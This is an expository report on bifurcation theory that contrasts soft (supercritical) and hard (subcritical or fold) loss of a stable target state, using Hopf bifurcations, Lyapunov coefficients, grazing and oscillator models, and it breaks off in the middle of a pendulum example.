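# Supercritical and subcritical bifurcations: soft and hard loss of a target state

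## Target states, basins and what a change of parameter can do

A bifurcation is a change in the kind of long-run behaviour a system has, which happens when a condition the system depends on reaches a particular value. Many systems, such as a pasture with its cattle, return to one steady state after small disturbances, and a bifurcation can make that state unstable in more than one way. In a supercritical bifurcation, a small stable state or oscillation branches off from the old state, and the system stays close to where it was. In a subcritical bifurcation, an unstable state or oscillation closes in on the old state until nothing nearby attracts the system, and the system moves away. Mathematicians call the supercritical outcome a soft loss of stability and the subcritical outcome a hard loss.

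Kuznetsov, in *Elements of Applied Bifurcation Theory*, compares two systems that show the difference. Each has two variables, which amount to a distance r from the target and an angle that advances by one radian per unit of time. The distances obey

- system A: dr/dt = μr − r³
- system B: dr/dt = μr + r³

where μ stands for some condition of operation, such as a load or a temperature. Suppose that μ is −0.01 today. A small deviation then shrinks by about one per cent per unit of time, in A and B alike. Now let the condition worsen slightly, to μ = +0.01. System A drifts out to a circle of radius 0.1 and goes round it indefinitely, which an observer would see as a slight wobble. System B, from an initial deviation of 0.01, makes about 37 ever wider turns and then, according to the equation, runs off to infinity. (In a real system some effect missing from the equation would stop the run, but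 not necessarily anywhere near the target.) Setting μ back to −0.01 always brings A home. It brings B home only if B is still within 0.1 of the target.

### Reading motion from a graph

The state of a system is the set of numbers that, under given conditions, determines what happens next. The equation of motion gives the velocity of the state, which is how fast and in which direction each number changes. When the state is a single number x, the equation dx/dt = f(x) can be drawn on one graph, with position x on the horizontal axis and velocity dx/dt on the vertical axis. The textbook chapter *Flows on the line* adds arrows to this graph to show the direction of motion. Combining the two on one graph is impractical with two or more state variables.

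x increases where the curve lies above the axis and decreases where it lies below. Each point where the curve meets the axis is an equilibrium, because x does not change there. If the curve crosses downwards from left to right, x moves back towards the crossing from both sides, so the equilibrium is stable. If it crosses upwards, x moves away and the equilibrium is unstable.

When μ = −1, the graph of dx/dt = μ + x² against x is a parabola that crosses the axis downwards at −1 and upwards at +1. A system that starts at 0.99 ends up at −1, but one that starts at 1.01 never does. So −1 is an attractor, meaning a state (or a repeating motion) that all nearby states approach over time. Everything to the left of +1 is its basin of attraction, the set of starting states from which the system ends up there. The equilibrium at +1 is unstable, so the system would never be found resting there, but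 it marks the edge of the basin.

Definitions of "attractor" vary. John Milnor's, in *On the Concept of Attractor*, requires only that a randomly chosen starting point have a positive chance of ending up there, and that no smaller closed set within the attractor attracts almost all of the same starting points. This allows some points right beside the attractor to escape. A stricter definition that rules this out is the useful one for studying how a target is lost, since a system hardly holds a target if the smallest push can dislodge it.

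A system with one state variable can only settle at an equilibrium or diverge. With two, it can also follow a cycle, a motion that repeats exactly. A limit cycle is a cycle with no other cycles in its immediate neighbourhood, and it may attract or repel. The circle of radius 0.1 in system A attracts. *Dynamical Systems and Their Bifurcations* (Dercole and Rinaldi, 2011) explains that systems with three or more variables can also have quasi-periodic and chaotic attractors. These attractors have basins too.

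The control parameter μ is a condition that changes slowly compared with the state. Here it is always scaled so that the target is stable for negative μ and lost at μ = 0. In the parabola example, raising μ lifts the whole curve. The two equilibria, at −√(−μ) and +√(−μ), approach each other, meet at μ = 0 and disappear. For positive μ, the velocity is positive everywhere and x increases without limit. This meeting and disappearance of a stable and an unstable state is called a fold.

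### Linear stability and the two ways to the boundary

Close to an equilibrium, a smooth curve is nearly straight, so a small deviation u obeys du/dt = λu, where λ is the slope of the curve at that point. The solution is u(t) = u(0)e^(λt). If λ is negative, the deviation decays, and |λ| is the rate of recovery. For the parabola, the slope at the target is −2√(−μ), which is −2 at μ = −1, −1 at μ = −0.25 and zero at the fold.

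With several variables, a table of slopes called the Jacobian matrix replaces the single slope. Each entry gives the effect of one variable on its own velocity or another's. The eigenvalues of the matrix are the rates at which particular patterns of deviation grow or shrink. If they are a complex pair a ± iω, the deviation spirals, turning at rate ω while its size changes at rate a. Lyapunov proved in 1892 that an equilibrium is stable if every eigenvalue has a negative real part. A single eigenvalue with a positive real part makes it unstable, because some deviations then grow however small they start.

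As μ changes, the eigenvalues move, and the target stays linearly stable until the real part of one of them reaches zero. Kuznetsov shows that, barring coincidences, this happens in only two ways. Either one real eigenvalue reaches zero, or a complex pair reaches the imaginary axis at ±iω, with ω > 0. Each event imposes one condition, which can be met by varying one parameter. Two such events happening at once would require tuning a second parameter, although symmetry can change this count. In a system with two variables, the determinant of the Jacobian is the product of the eigenvalues and the trace is their sum, so a zero determinant indicates the real crossing, and a zero trace with a positive determinant indicates the complex one.

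At a real crossing, the target usually meets an unstable equilibrium and vanishes, as in the fold, though in systems with mirror symmetry the central equilibrium can survive and become unstable. At a complex crossing, called a Hopf bifurcation, no eigenvalue is zero, so the equilibrium equations still have a solution for nearby values of μ. The equilibrium therefore always survives, but it stops attracting, and nearby states spiral away from it. Systems A and B, whose eigenvalues are μ ± i, both lose their target this way.

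### Target states and optimizing systems

Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines optimization in the same terms. For Flint, an optimizing system tends to evolve towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger basin of attraction, and continues to do so despite perturbations. One example is a program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent. If someone overwrites its current estimate mid-run, it still converges to the same answer. Another is a team of builders, who will replace a wall the day after someone removes it. Billiard balls in motion are not an optimizing system, since nudging one ball changes where they all come to rest. Nor is a bottle cap, because although it keeps water in, a molecule that gets outside has no tendency to return.

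Flint identifies the target configuration set with what dynamical systems theory calls an attractor. The match is close enough to use "target" for "attractor" below, though it is loose in several places. A target set may contain many attractors, as when a ball can settle in any of several hollows or a tree can reach full size in many shapes. By the usual definition, such as the one in MathWorld's *Attractor*, an attractor cannot be split into smaller attractors with separate basins. So "target state" here means the state, or small set of states, to which the system returns.

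Flint first correctly excludes a satellite in orbit, because after a push it follows a new orbit, but then mistakenly gives it as an example of a limit cycle. In the idealised case, its orbit cannot be a limit cycle because other closed orbits lie arbitrarily close to it.

A further difficulty is that every physical system eventually runs down. Flint suggests either assuming an external power supply or considering behaviour only up to some time T. A slowly failing power supply fits naturally into the present scheme as a control parameter.

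Another objection is that the definition is too broad. *Defining optimization*, a later discussion, notes that most definitions would count very simple systems with attractors as optimizing, although few people would find them impressive. This is a reasonable objection to a theory of intelligence, but it matters little for how a target is lost, since that question is the same for a rolling ball and a building crew.

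### Disturbing the state and changing the parameter

A system pushed outside one of Flint's basins no longer evolves towards its old target. Flint also considers another kind of perturbation, using the example of a robot whose goal is to bring a ball to the bottom of a valley. Moving the ball tests the robot's competence, but flipping a sign in the robot's code can make it carry the ball to the highest point instead. Flint treats the whole valley, including the code, as one closed physical system, so both interventions count as perturbations of its configuration. It is useful to distinguish them when studying loss of stability, because moving the ball changes only the state, while editing the code changes the equation of motion.

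A model of grazing shows what is at stake. Dercole and Rinaldi give it in the form

dx/dt = rx(1 − x/K) − axp/(1 + aτx)

where x is the amount of grass and p the number of cattle. Grass grows at rate r up to a ceiling K, and each animal eats more when there is more grass, up to a limit that τ sets. Take r, a and τ equal to 1, K equal to 10, and count the cattle in hundreds. The positive equilibria then solve (1 − x/10)(1 + x) = p, which gives the following values.

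| Cattle | Grass at the target | Edge of the basin | Loss of grass the target can absorb |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 7.7 | 1.3 | 6.4 |
| 300 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| 302 | 4.7 | 4.3 | 0.4 |
| 303 | none | none | none |

A drought that destroys two units of grass is a disturbance of the state. With 200 cattle, the pasture drops to 5.7 and recovers. With 300, it drops to 3.0, below the edge of the basin, and the grass dwindles to nothing. The drought is the same in both cases, but the extra cattle have shrunk the basin. At 303, the target meets the edge of its basin in a fold, and the grass disappears even without a drought. Removing the last animal added does not bring the grass back, because a nearly bare pasture recovers only if the herd falls below 100.

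Most changes of parameter are harmless. If no bifurcation lies between the old value and the new one, a small step moves the attractor and its basin only slightly, so a system at the old attractor is inside the new basin and moves to the new attractor. Going from 200 cattle to 201 is such a step. Going from 302 to 303 is an equally small step but crosses a bifurcation, and a farmer who had added one animal a year would have had no reason to expect a change from the grass alone, which had declined smoothly until then.

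Experience with past disturbances therefore becomes a less reliable guide as the parameter changes. A long record of recoveries from drought at 200 cattle is good evidence about the basin at 200 cattle, but it provides little evidence about the basin at 300 unless someone also knows how the basin depends on herd size.

### What the eigenvalues leave out

Linear stability analysis shows when a steady state loses stability. Kuznetsov works through a predator-prey model in which predators die at rate d and convert food into growth at a rate of at most c. The parameter α is the prey density at which predators feed at half their maximum rate, on a scale where prey without predators would settle at 1. The two species can coexist at a steady level, and setting the trace of the Jacobian to zero shows that this steady state loses stability when α falls to (c − d)/(c + d). This threshold does not depend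 on the growth rate of the prey, and with c = 2 and d = 1 it is one third. The analysis does not show whether the populations will then oscillate gently around the old level or swing far away from it.

Systems A and B have the same Jacobian for every value of μ, so they share the same eigenvalues, threshold and rate of recovery from small pushes right up to that threshold. An engineer who measured only small recoveries could not tell them apart, but could do so by giving each a large push. At μ = −0.01, system A returns from any distance, while B returns only from within 0.1.

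For a Hopf bifurcation, the answer depends on the behaviour at μ = 0, where the linear term in r vanishes and only the cubic term remains. System A then obeys dr/dt = −r³, and a deviation of 0.1 still decays, but slowly, taking 150 units of time to halve. System B obeys dr/dt = +r³, and the same deviation doubles in 37.5 units. Linearization discards the cubic terms, so the eigenvalues cannot distinguish the two systems.

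## Supercritical and subcritical bifurcations

The cubic terms that linearization discards decide between systems A and B, and a system with one state variable already shows how. Take

dx/dt = μx − x³

Replacing x by −x reverses the velocity, so the system behaves the same way on both sides of zero. A ruler squeezed from both ends has the same symmetry, since it can bow to either side. The symmetry rules out constant and quadratic terms, because each would push x in the same direction on both sides of zero.

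The right-hand side factors into x(μ − x²). It vanishes at x = 0 for every μ and, once μ is positive, also at x = ±√μ. The slope of the curve is μ − 3x². At the target, x = 0, the slope is μ, so the target loses stability when μ becomes positive. At ±√μ the slope is μ − 3μ = −2μ, so the new equilibria are stable. At μ = 0.01 they lie at ±0.1, and the state settles at whichever is on its side of zero. This bifurcation is supercritical, and it is called a pitchfork because the equilibria form a three-pronged fork when plotted against μ.

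Now reverse the sign of the cubic term:

dx/dt = μx + x³

The outer equilibria are now at ±√(−μ) and exist only while μ is negative. The slope there is again μ − 3μ = −2μ, but this is positive when μ is negative, so they are unstable. The target's basin is the interval between them, which extends 0.5 to either side of the target at μ = −0.25, 0.1 at μ = −0.01 and 0.01 at μ = −0.0001. At μ = 0 the two unstable equilibria meet the target in a subcritical pitchfork, and for μ > 0 the only equilibrium is zero, which is unstable.

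### The Hopf bifurcation

Written out in its two variables, system A is

- dx/dt = μx − y − x(x² + y²)
- dy/dt = x + μy − y(x² + y²)

Multiplying the first equation by x and the second by y, then adding them, gives r dr/dt = μr² − r⁴, where r² = x² + y². Dividing by r gives back dr/dt = μr − r³, and a similar calculation gives back the steady rotation. The equation for r is the same as the pitchfork's, but r is a distance, so it cannot be negative, and a constant positive r describes a circle. For positive μ, system A therefore has a single stable cycle of radius √μ.

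The cycle's radius is √μ, so it grows quickly at first. Raising μ from zero to 0.0001 produces a cycle of radius 0.01, and at μ = 0.01 the radius is 0.1. Doubling the radius requires quadrupling μ. A state near the cycle approaches it at rate 2μ, so at μ = 0.01 a deviation takes about 35 units of time to halve.

In system B, where dr/dt = μr + r³, a repelling cycle of radius √(−μ) exists when μ is negative. States that start inside the cycle spiral in to the target, and those that start outside spiral away. No trajectory can cross the cycle, so it is the edge of the target's basin of attraction. As μ rises to zero, the cycle shrinks onto the target and vanishes.

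Kuznetsov helps explain why a cycle appears by first dropping the cubic terms. Then dr/dt = μr, so every circle around the target is a cycle at μ = 0, and there are no cycles at any other value of μ. If μ is plotted as a third axis perpendicular to the x-y plane, these cycles fill the plane μ = 0. Restoring the cubic terms bends this plane into a bowl that opens towards positive μ in system A and negative μ in system B. Each value of μ on the open side then has exactly one cycle.

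Eberhard Hopf proved in 1942 that this happens in general. Golubitsky and Rabinowitz, in *Commentary*, divide the result into two theorems. The first is that a family of periodic motions branches off whenever a complex pair of eigenvalues crosses the imaginary axis at non-zero speed and no other eigenvalue lies on the axis. Hopf doubted that this was new and credited the methods to Poincaré, and Andronov had already obtained the results for two variables. The second theorem is that the new cycles are either supercritical and stable or subcritical and unstable, provided that a number calculated from the linear, quadratic and cubic terms of the equations is not zero.

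The names "supercritical" and "subcritical" can mislead because they suggest that the cycle exists after or before the critical value, respectively, and Kuznetsov warns that "before" and "after" depend on which way the parameter is moved. For example, the equation dx/dt = −μx + x³ has its outer equilibria at positive μ, but they are unstable and the pitchfork is subcritical. Steinherr Zazo and Rademacher (2020), in *Lyapunov coefficients for Hopf bifurcations in systems with piecewise smooth nonlinearity*, avoid the problem by describing supercritical cycles as coexisting with the less stable equilibrium and subcritical cycles as coexisting with the more stable one. The two ways of naming agree if the target is stable for negative μ, as in this report.

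### The first Lyapunov coefficient

Models of real systems rarely look like A or B, because they have quadratic terms, several kinds of cubic term and variables in different units. But Kuznetsov shows that for two variables, a change of coordinates brings almost every Hopf bifurcation into one of these two forms. The calculation produces a single number whose sign determines which one.

Set μ to zero and let A be the Jacobian matrix at the target, with eigenvalues ±iω. Find a complex vector q with Aq = iωq, and a second vector p with Aᵀp = −iωp, where Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns exchanged. Scale p so that p̄·q = 1 (the bar stands for the complex conjugate). If u is the deviation from the target, the complex number z = p̄·u contains both of its components. The size of z measures the distance from the target and its angle measures the phase of the oscillation. In terms of z, the equations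 of motion become

dz/dt = iωz + ½g20z² + g11zz̄ + ½g02z̄² + ½g21z²z̄ + …

The dots stand for the other cubic terms and all higher-order terms. The coefficients g20, g11 and g02 come from the second derivatives of the original equations, and g21 comes from the third derivatives.

A smooth change of coordinates can remove all the quadratic terms, and a further one can remove every cubic term except z²z̄. Removing a term requires dividing by a combination of the eigenvalues, and for z²z̄ that combination is twice their real part, which is zero at the boundary. Physically, z²z̄ survives because it equals z|z|², so it turns at the same rate as z and pushes the state in the same direction, inwards or outwards, all the way round. The other terms turn at different rates, so their direct effects cancel over a full turn.

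Removing the quadratic terms alters the coefficient of the surviving cubic term, however, so they still affect the answer. Kuznetsov's formula combines both contributions:

l1 = Re(i·g20·g11 + ω·g21) / (2ω²)

Here Re means the real part, and l1 is the first Lyapunov coefficient. In suitable time units, the distance r from the target obeys dr/dt = βr + l1r³ near the boundary, where β is the real part of the eigenvalues divided by ω. If l1 is negative, a stable cycle of radius √(−β/l1) exists for positive β, and the bifurcation is supercritical. If l1 is positive, an unstable cycle exists for negative β, and the bifurcation is subcritical. g02 does not appear because, at this order, it affects only the speed of rotation.

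Rescaling q changes the size of l1 but not its sign, so a value of −10 in one model does not mean a gentler loss than −1 in another. Terms of fourth and higher order do not change the qualitative behaviour close to the boundary unless l1 is zero.

An oscillator with one adjustable coefficient makes a good test:

d²x/dt² − (μ + bx²)dx/dt + x = 0

This describes a weight on a spring with friction −(μ + bx²), which becomes a driving force when it is negative. While the oscillation is small, x stays close to r cos t over any one turn. The energy, r²/2, changes at the rate (μ + bx²)(dx/dt)². Over a full turn, sin²t averages 1/2 and cos²t sin²t averages 1/8, so r dr/dt = μr²/2 + br⁴/8, and therefore

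dr/dt = μr/2 + br³/8

The sign of b determines whether the bifurcation is supercritical or subcritical. With b = −1, it is supercritical because friction increases with displacement and limits the swings. This is van der Pol's oscillator, a classic model of vacuum-tube circuits, and it has a stable cycle of radius 2√μ, or 0.2 at μ = 0.01. With b = +1, it is subcritical because larger displacements increase the drive, and an unstable cycle of radius 2√(−μ) surrounds the target while μ is negative. The general formula gives the same classification. There are no quadratic terms, so g20 and g11 are zero. With ω = 1, q = (1, i)/2 and p = (1, i), the remaining coefficient is g21 = b/4, which gives l1 = b/8.

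Quadratic terms can also decide the matter without any cubic ones. Kuznetsov (2010), in *Bifurcation Phenomena*, works out the example

- dx/dt = y
- dy/dt = −x + μy + x² + xy + y²

and finds l1 = 1/4, so the bifurcation is subcritical. Changing +xy to −xy would be a small edit to the model, but it turns l1 into −1/4 and the bifurcation supercritical. Someone who looked only for a cubic term with a telling sign would find nothing in either version.

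The same formula settles the predator-prey model, for which linear analysis gave only the threshold, α = (c − d)/(c + d). Kuznetsov first multiplies both equations by α + x, where x is the number of prey. This changes how fast the populations move along their paths but not the paths themselves, and it leaves only polynomials. The calculation then gives g11 = −rcd²/(c + d) and g21 = −3rc²d², where r is the growth rate of the prey, and the result is

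l1 = −rc²d²/ω

This is negative for all permitted values of r, c and d, so a small stable cycle always replaces the steady state. In the numerator of the formula, the cubic term contributes −3ωrc²d² and the quadratic terms contribute +ωrc²d². The quadratic contribution alone would always make the bifurcation subcritical, but it cancels only a third of the cubic contribution. The steady state loses stability as α falls, so the cycle exists for values of α below the threshold.

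### Variables that are stable by themselves

Most systems of interest have more than two variables. At the boundary, all the eigenvalues except the critical one or pair typically still have negative real parts. It is tempting to ignore the directions that belong to them, because disturbances in those directions die out. An example with two variables shows why this can give the wrong answer:

- dx/dt = μx − x³ + xy
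- dy/dt = −y + cx²

At μ = 0 the eigenvalues are 0 for x and −1 for y. If y is held at zero, what remains is the supercritical pitchfork. But y does not stay at zero when x moves away from it. Near the boundary x changes slowly, while y adjusts at rate 1, so y soon settles close to cx² and then follows it. Putting y = cx² into the first equation gives

dx/dt = μx + (c − 1)x³

The cubic coefficient has changed from −1 to c − 1. For c = 0.5 the bifurcation is still supercritical, but the new states lie at ±√(2μ), which is ±0.14 at μ = 0.01 instead of ±0.1. For c = 2 the coefficient is +1 and the bifurcation is subcritical. Unstable equilibria at x = ±√(−μ) approach the target as μ rises to zero, and once μ is positive, a small deviation grows without limit. A disturbance of y alone still decays at rate 1 for any c, but the response of y to x changes the boundary from soft to hard when c exceeds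 1.

The curve that y follows is a centre manifold, which is a curve or surface that passes through the target tangent to the critical directions. Trajectories that start on it stay on it, at least locally. When all the other eigenvalues have negative real parts, nearby states approach it quickly and then move along it slowly. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Hopf bifurcation*, the essential motion in a Hopf bifurcation in n variables takes place on a two-dimensional surface, and close to the target the remaining n − 2 directions behave like simple linear decay or growth. A system with a million variables can thus have a boundary as simple as that of system A or B, although all million may affect which of the two it resembles.

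The mistake can go the other way too. Kuznetsov's example is

- dx/dt = xy + x³
- dy/dt = −y − 2x²

The target attracts because y follows −2x², which makes dx/dt equal to −x³ to leading order. If y were fixed at zero, dx/dt would be x³ and the target would repel.

The stability of an oscillator can also depend on timing. In a feedback-control model by Moon and Rand, which Kuznetsov sets as an exercise, an oscillator, d²x/dt² + x = −xv, is coupled to a variable v with dv/dt = −v + αx². Without v, the oscillator would neither gain nor lose amplitude. With it, the target is stable if α is negative and unstable if α is positive. Because v lags behind x², the extra force it produces is slightly out of step with the displacement and adds or removes a little energy on every swing. If v responded instantly, the force would depend on position alone, and the oscillator would have no net gain or loss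 of energy.

Kuznetsov also gives a formula for l1 with any number of variables. The formula has three parts. The first comes directly from the cubic terms, the second from the steady shift that the oscillation causes in the variables' average values, and the third from their response at twice the oscillation's frequency. In one of Kuznetsov's examples, a feedback controller with three variables and a single quadratic term, the cubic part is zero, so l1 depends only on the other two parts. It is negative for every controller setting at which the Hopf bifurcation occurs.

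The calculation grows quickly with the size of the model. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Elimination Methods for Computing Invariant Algebraic Surfaces and Hopf Bifurcations*, call the usual normal-form computation very laborious. For polynomial equations, they first derive exact conditions for a Hopf bifurcation, then evaluate l1 at sample points by combining algebra with numerical computation. They also found a gap in earlier algebraic criteria for the first step, locating Hopf points.

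Extending the example with x and y shows what to expect when there are many variables. Suppose that x is coupled to a large number of stable variables, where the j-th adds a term bjxyj to dx/dt and obeys dyj/dt = −kjyj + cjx². Each yj settles near cjx²/kj, so the cubic coefficient becomes

−1 + b1c1/k1 + b2c2/k2 + …

Because the contributions add, a thousand variables that each contribute 0.002 raise the coefficient from −1 to +1, although removing any one would make no noticeable difference. Slow variables, those with small kj, contribute more than fast ones with the same couplings. An experimenter who isolates the failing part of such a system and holds everything else constant would measure −1 and expect a soft loss. A test of the whole system has to leave the other variables free to respond and last long enough for the slow ones to do so.

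### Equations with kinks

All these formulas rely on second and third derivatives, which some systems lack where they are needed. Networks of rectified linear units are an important example. Each unit passes on a positive input unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero, so its graph is two straight lines that meet at a kink. *Existence of n-cycles and border-collision bifurcations in piecewise-linear continuous maps* (2019) treats recurrent networks of these units, which feed their state back into themselves at each step, as maps made of linear pieces. The second and third derivatives are zero on each piece and do not exist at a kink. Such networks can undergo border-collision bifurcations, which occur when a steady state or cycle reaches a kink and have no counterpart in smooth systems.

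The first case is a target that lies inside one linear piece, some distance from the nearest kink, in a continuous-time system. If a complex pair of eigenvalues crosses the imaginary axis, no cubic term near the target stops the growth or speeds it up. The state spirals outwards until it reaches a kink, and what happens next depends on the pieces beyond. Even if the state then settles onto a stable cycle, that cycle does not grow from radius zero as in system A, because it has to extend at least as far as the kink. In the oscillators of *Slow passage through a Hopf-like bifurcation in piecewise linear systems* (2021), whether such a bifurcation is supercritical or subcritical depends on how the slopes of the pieces compare.

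A change of parameter can also move the target itself onto a kink. Simpson (2019), in *Twenty Hopf-like bifurcations in piecewise-smooth dynamical systems*, analyses this for two variables in continuous time. Suppose that the eigenvalues are λL ± iωL on the left of the kink, where the target is stable, and λR ± iωR on the right, where it is unstable. When the target is exactly on the kink, a nearby state spends half of each turn on either side. The left half multiplies its distance from the target by e^(πλL/ωL) and the right half by e^(πλR/ωR). The sign of

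λL/ωL + λR/ωR

therefore takes over the role of l1. If the sum is negative, a stable cycle appears as the target crosses the kink, and if it is positive, an unstable cycle closes in beforehand.

With λL = −0.3, λR = 0.1 and both frequencies equal to 1, the sum is −0.2. Each full turn then reduces the distance to 53 per cent of its previous value, and the bifurcation is supercritical. If λR is 0.5 instead, the sum is +0.2, each turn increases the distance by 87 per cent, and the bifurcation is subcritical. In both cases small disturbances decay at rate 0.3 right up to the collision, where the real part of the eigenvalues jumps from negative to positive without passing through zero. An observer would therefore see no slowing of recovery before the bifurcation.

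The new cycle also grows differently. Its size is proportional to μ instead of √μ, so doubling the cycle takes a doubling of μ, whereas a smooth system needs a quadrupling. *A Compendium of Hopf-Like Bifurcations in Piecewise-Smooth Dynamical Systems* (2018) attributes this linear growth, which most of its twenty bifurcations share, to the piecewise-linear equations that govern them. These equations look the same at every magnification, so moving the target twice as far from the kink doubles the size of everything around it, including the cycle.

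Simpson's rule is only a guide to what a large recurrent network might do, because such a network updates in steps and has many more than two variables. The number of variables is a serious difference because, as Simpson points out, a system with kinks may have no centre manifold. Without one, analysts cannot reduce the problem to one or two critical directions, and in higher dimensions the collision may produce other behaviour, including chaos.

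Milder kinks leave more of the smooth theory standing. The drag on a ship, for instance, is proportional to u|u|, where u is its speed through the water. This function has a well-defined slope at zero but no second derivative there. In the simplest version, du/dt = μu − u|u|, the new state is at u = μ, so at μ = 0.01 it lies at 0.01, compared with 0.1 for the pitchfork. Steinherr Zazo and Rademacher study Hopf bifurcations with terms of this type. They write the nonlinear part of dv/dt as a11v|v| + a12v|w| + a21w|v| + a22w|w|, and that of dw/dt in the same way with coefficients b11 to b22. When the linear part is a plain rotation with growth or decay, as in systems A and B, the sign of

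σ = 2a11 + a12 + b21 + 2b22

decides the kind. As with l1, negative means supercritical. The radius of the cycle is approximately 3π|μ|/(2|σ|), which for σ = −4 and μ = 0.01 is about 0.012. Ordinary quadratic terms push the state outwards on one side of the target and inwards on the other, so their direct effects cancel over a turn. A term such as v|v| pushes the same way on both sides, which is why it takes effect one order earlier than a cubic term.

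Steinherr Zazo and Rademacher prove that rounding off the kink and applying the usual formula for l1 is unreliable. Whenever the four coefficients in σ do not all have the same sign, some smooth approximation, as close to the original as one likes, gives the opposite kind of bifurcation. This can happen even if each rounded version of |v| or |w| is symmetric and convex, like the original. The rounded system then behaves differently from the kinked one only very close to the target, which is where l1 is calculated.

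## Soft and hard loss of stability

The words "soft" and "hard" come from the study of oscillators. Ginoux (2015), in *Self-Excited Oscillations*, traces the mathematical side to Henri Poincaré, who demonstrated a stable limit cycle in lectures on wireless telegraphy in 1908. The lectures fell into obscurity. In 1929 the Soviet physicist Aleksandr Andronov pointed out in a short note that Poincaré's limit cycles correspond to the oscillations of self-sustaining devices such as clocks.

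The Encyclopedia of Mathematics article *Auto-oscillation* describes two ways that oscillation can start in such a device when a knob is turned. With soft generation, the amplitude grows steadily from zero and falls steadily back to zero when the knob is turned back. With hard generation, the system passes from rest to an oscillation of finite size, and when the knob is turned back, the oscillation stops at a different setting from the one at which it started.

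A radio engineer wants the oscillation, but for someone who wants a steady state, its onset is a failure. Nikolai Bautin, a member of Andronov's school, took the second view in a 1949 book, where he called stability boundaries either safe or dangerous. Going slightly past a safe boundary causes only a small, reversible change in the state, while going past a dangerous one by any amount, however small, causes a large, irreversible change. These terms also apply when stability is lost without oscillation.

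Bautin's terms "safe" and "dangerous" are still in use. Shilnikov (1975) used "dangerous" in the title *Theory of the bifurcation of dynamical systems and dangerous boundaries*. Mustafina (2024), in *Safe and Dangerous Bifurcation Points in Non-Autonomous Dynamical Systems*, uses both terms and gives formulas that apply to the original equations without requiring a normal form. Arnol'd (1983), in *Singularities, bifurcations, and catastrophes*, returned to the oscillator terms, contrasting soft growth with a hard loss of stability, in which the system jumps to a different regime. Kuznetsov calls the two cases "noncatastrophic" and "catastrophic".

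### Stability exactly at the boundary

The modern definition replaces the vague terms "slight" and "large" with a condition at a single parameter value. A point on the stability boundary of an equilibrium is safe if the equilibrium is still asymptotically stable there, meaning that nearby states stay nearby and eventually return to it. The point is dangerous if the equilibrium is unstable there, meaning that some states leave a fixed neighbourhood of the equilibrium however close to it they start.

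The same definitions apply when the target is a cycle. Only the distance from the cycle matters, so a disturbed system may return to it out of step with its original motion. The definitions require the cycle to exist at the boundary, but it does not always exist there. For example, a cycle can grow, with a lengthening period, until it meets an unstable equilibrium at the boundary and ceases to exist.

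For systems A and B, the condition concerns the two equations that remain at μ = 0. The solution of dr/dt = −r³ is

r(t) = r₀/√(1 + 2r₀²t)

where r₀ is the starting distance. This tends to zero, though very slowly. From 0.1 it takes 4,950 units of time to reach 0.01. The solution of dr/dt = +r³ has a minus sign in place of the plus, so the denominator reaches zero at t = 1/(2r₀²) and r becomes infinite. That takes 50 units from 0.1 and 5,000 from 0.01. The boundary is therefore safe for A and dangerous for B.

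Behaviour at μ = 0 determines what happens at small positive μ because a small enough increase in μ cannot reverse the inward motion on a given circle. In system A, every state on the circle of radius 0.1 moves inwards at speed 0.001 when μ = 0. Raising μ adds an outward speed of 0.1μ, which is too small to reverse the motion while μ is below 0.01, so a state inside the circle cannot leave it. Smaller circles confine states in the same way, but over smaller ranges of μ. For the circle of radius 0.01, μ must be below 0.0001.

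The loss of stability is soft whenever the target is asymptotically stable at μ = 0, whether or not a cubic term stabilises it. Around such an equilibrium one can draw a closed surface, as small as one likes, that every trajectory crosses inwards. The inward speed has a positive minimum on this surface, so a small enough change in μ cannot reverse it. The system therefore stays within a region that shrinks to the target as μ falls to zero. Inside that region it may settle at an equilibrium or follow a cycle. If three eigenvalues reach zero together, it may even become chaotic at once, but the chaos would stay within the same small region.

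The converse follows from the system's behavior over a finite time. At μ = 0, system B goes from 0.01 to 0.5 in 4,998 units of time. Over any fixed period, a small enough change in μ changes a trajectory only slightly, so at a tiny positive μ the system still reaches about 0.5. Moving μ closer to zero does not make the system end up any closer to the target.

If the equations are exactly linear, the boundary is neither safe nor dangerous, because every circle around the target is a cycle at μ = 0 and the target is stable but does not attract. This is a rare coincidence in smooth systems, but it is normal at a complex crossing in a network of rectified linear units, provided that the target lies inside one linear piece.

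### Which boundaries are dangerous

An equilibrium with no special symmetry or constraint has three kinds of boundary:

- a fold, which is dangerous
- a Hopf bifurcation with negative l1, which is safe
- a Hopf bifurcation with positive l1, which is dangerous

For the fold, the equation at μ = 0 is dx/dt = x². A state that starts at −0.1 moves slowly back towards zero and covers half the distance in 10 units of time. A state that starts at +0.1 reaches infinity in the same time. The target is therefore unstable, because states just below zero return to it but states above zero move away however close they start. In system B at μ = 0, no other state returns to the target.

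Reversing the sign of the x² term in a fold only swaps the side from which states return with the side on which they escape, so the loss of stability is hard with either sign. A fold therefore has no supercritical version, and hard loss includes more than subcritical bifurcations. The pasture that collapsed at 303 cattle went through a fold. Its target state disappeared, whereas in a subcritical pitchfork or Hopf bifurcation it would have remained as an unstable state.

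The target also moves as it approaches a fold. For dx/dt = μ + x², it moves from −1 to 0 as μ goes from −1 to 0, and it covers the last tenth of that distance in the last hundredth of the change in μ. Arnol'd notes that the stable and unstable equilibria meet at infinite speed, and says this is why a catastrophe is so hard to fight once it seems imminent.

A constraint on the state can turn a dangerous boundary into a safe one. Take

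dx/dt = μx − x²

At μ = 0 this is −x², so positive deviations decay and negative ones escape, and the boundary is dangerous. But if x is the number of people with an infection, it cannot be negative, and the number of cases still returns to zero from every possible state. When μ becomes positive, the number of cases settles at x = μ, which grows from zero, so the loss is soft. Whether a loss counts as soft or hard therefore depends on which disturbances are possible.

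### Explosive bifurcations

In *Safe, explosive, and dangerous bifurcations in dissipative dynamical systems* (1994), Thompson, Stewart and Ueda list the typical ways an attractor, chaotic or not, can change as one parameter varies. They sort these changes by whether the attractor changes continuously, because an observer would see this during a slow sweep of the parameter. This gives three classes, compared with Bautin's two.

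*Climate tipping as a noisy bifurcation* (Thompson and Sieber, 2010) summarises safe, dangerous and explosive bifurcations. In a safe bifurcation, a new attractor grows continuously, with one outcome and no hysteresis. In a dangerous one, the current attractor suddenly disappears and the system jumps to another, always with hysteresis and sometimes with more than one possible outcome. Explosive bifurcations are less common and lie between the two: the attractor suddenly becomes much larger, but there is no hysteresis.

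A pendulum in thick oil, turned by a motor, shows how this can happen. In suitable units its angle θ obeys

dθ/dt = μ + 1 − cos θ

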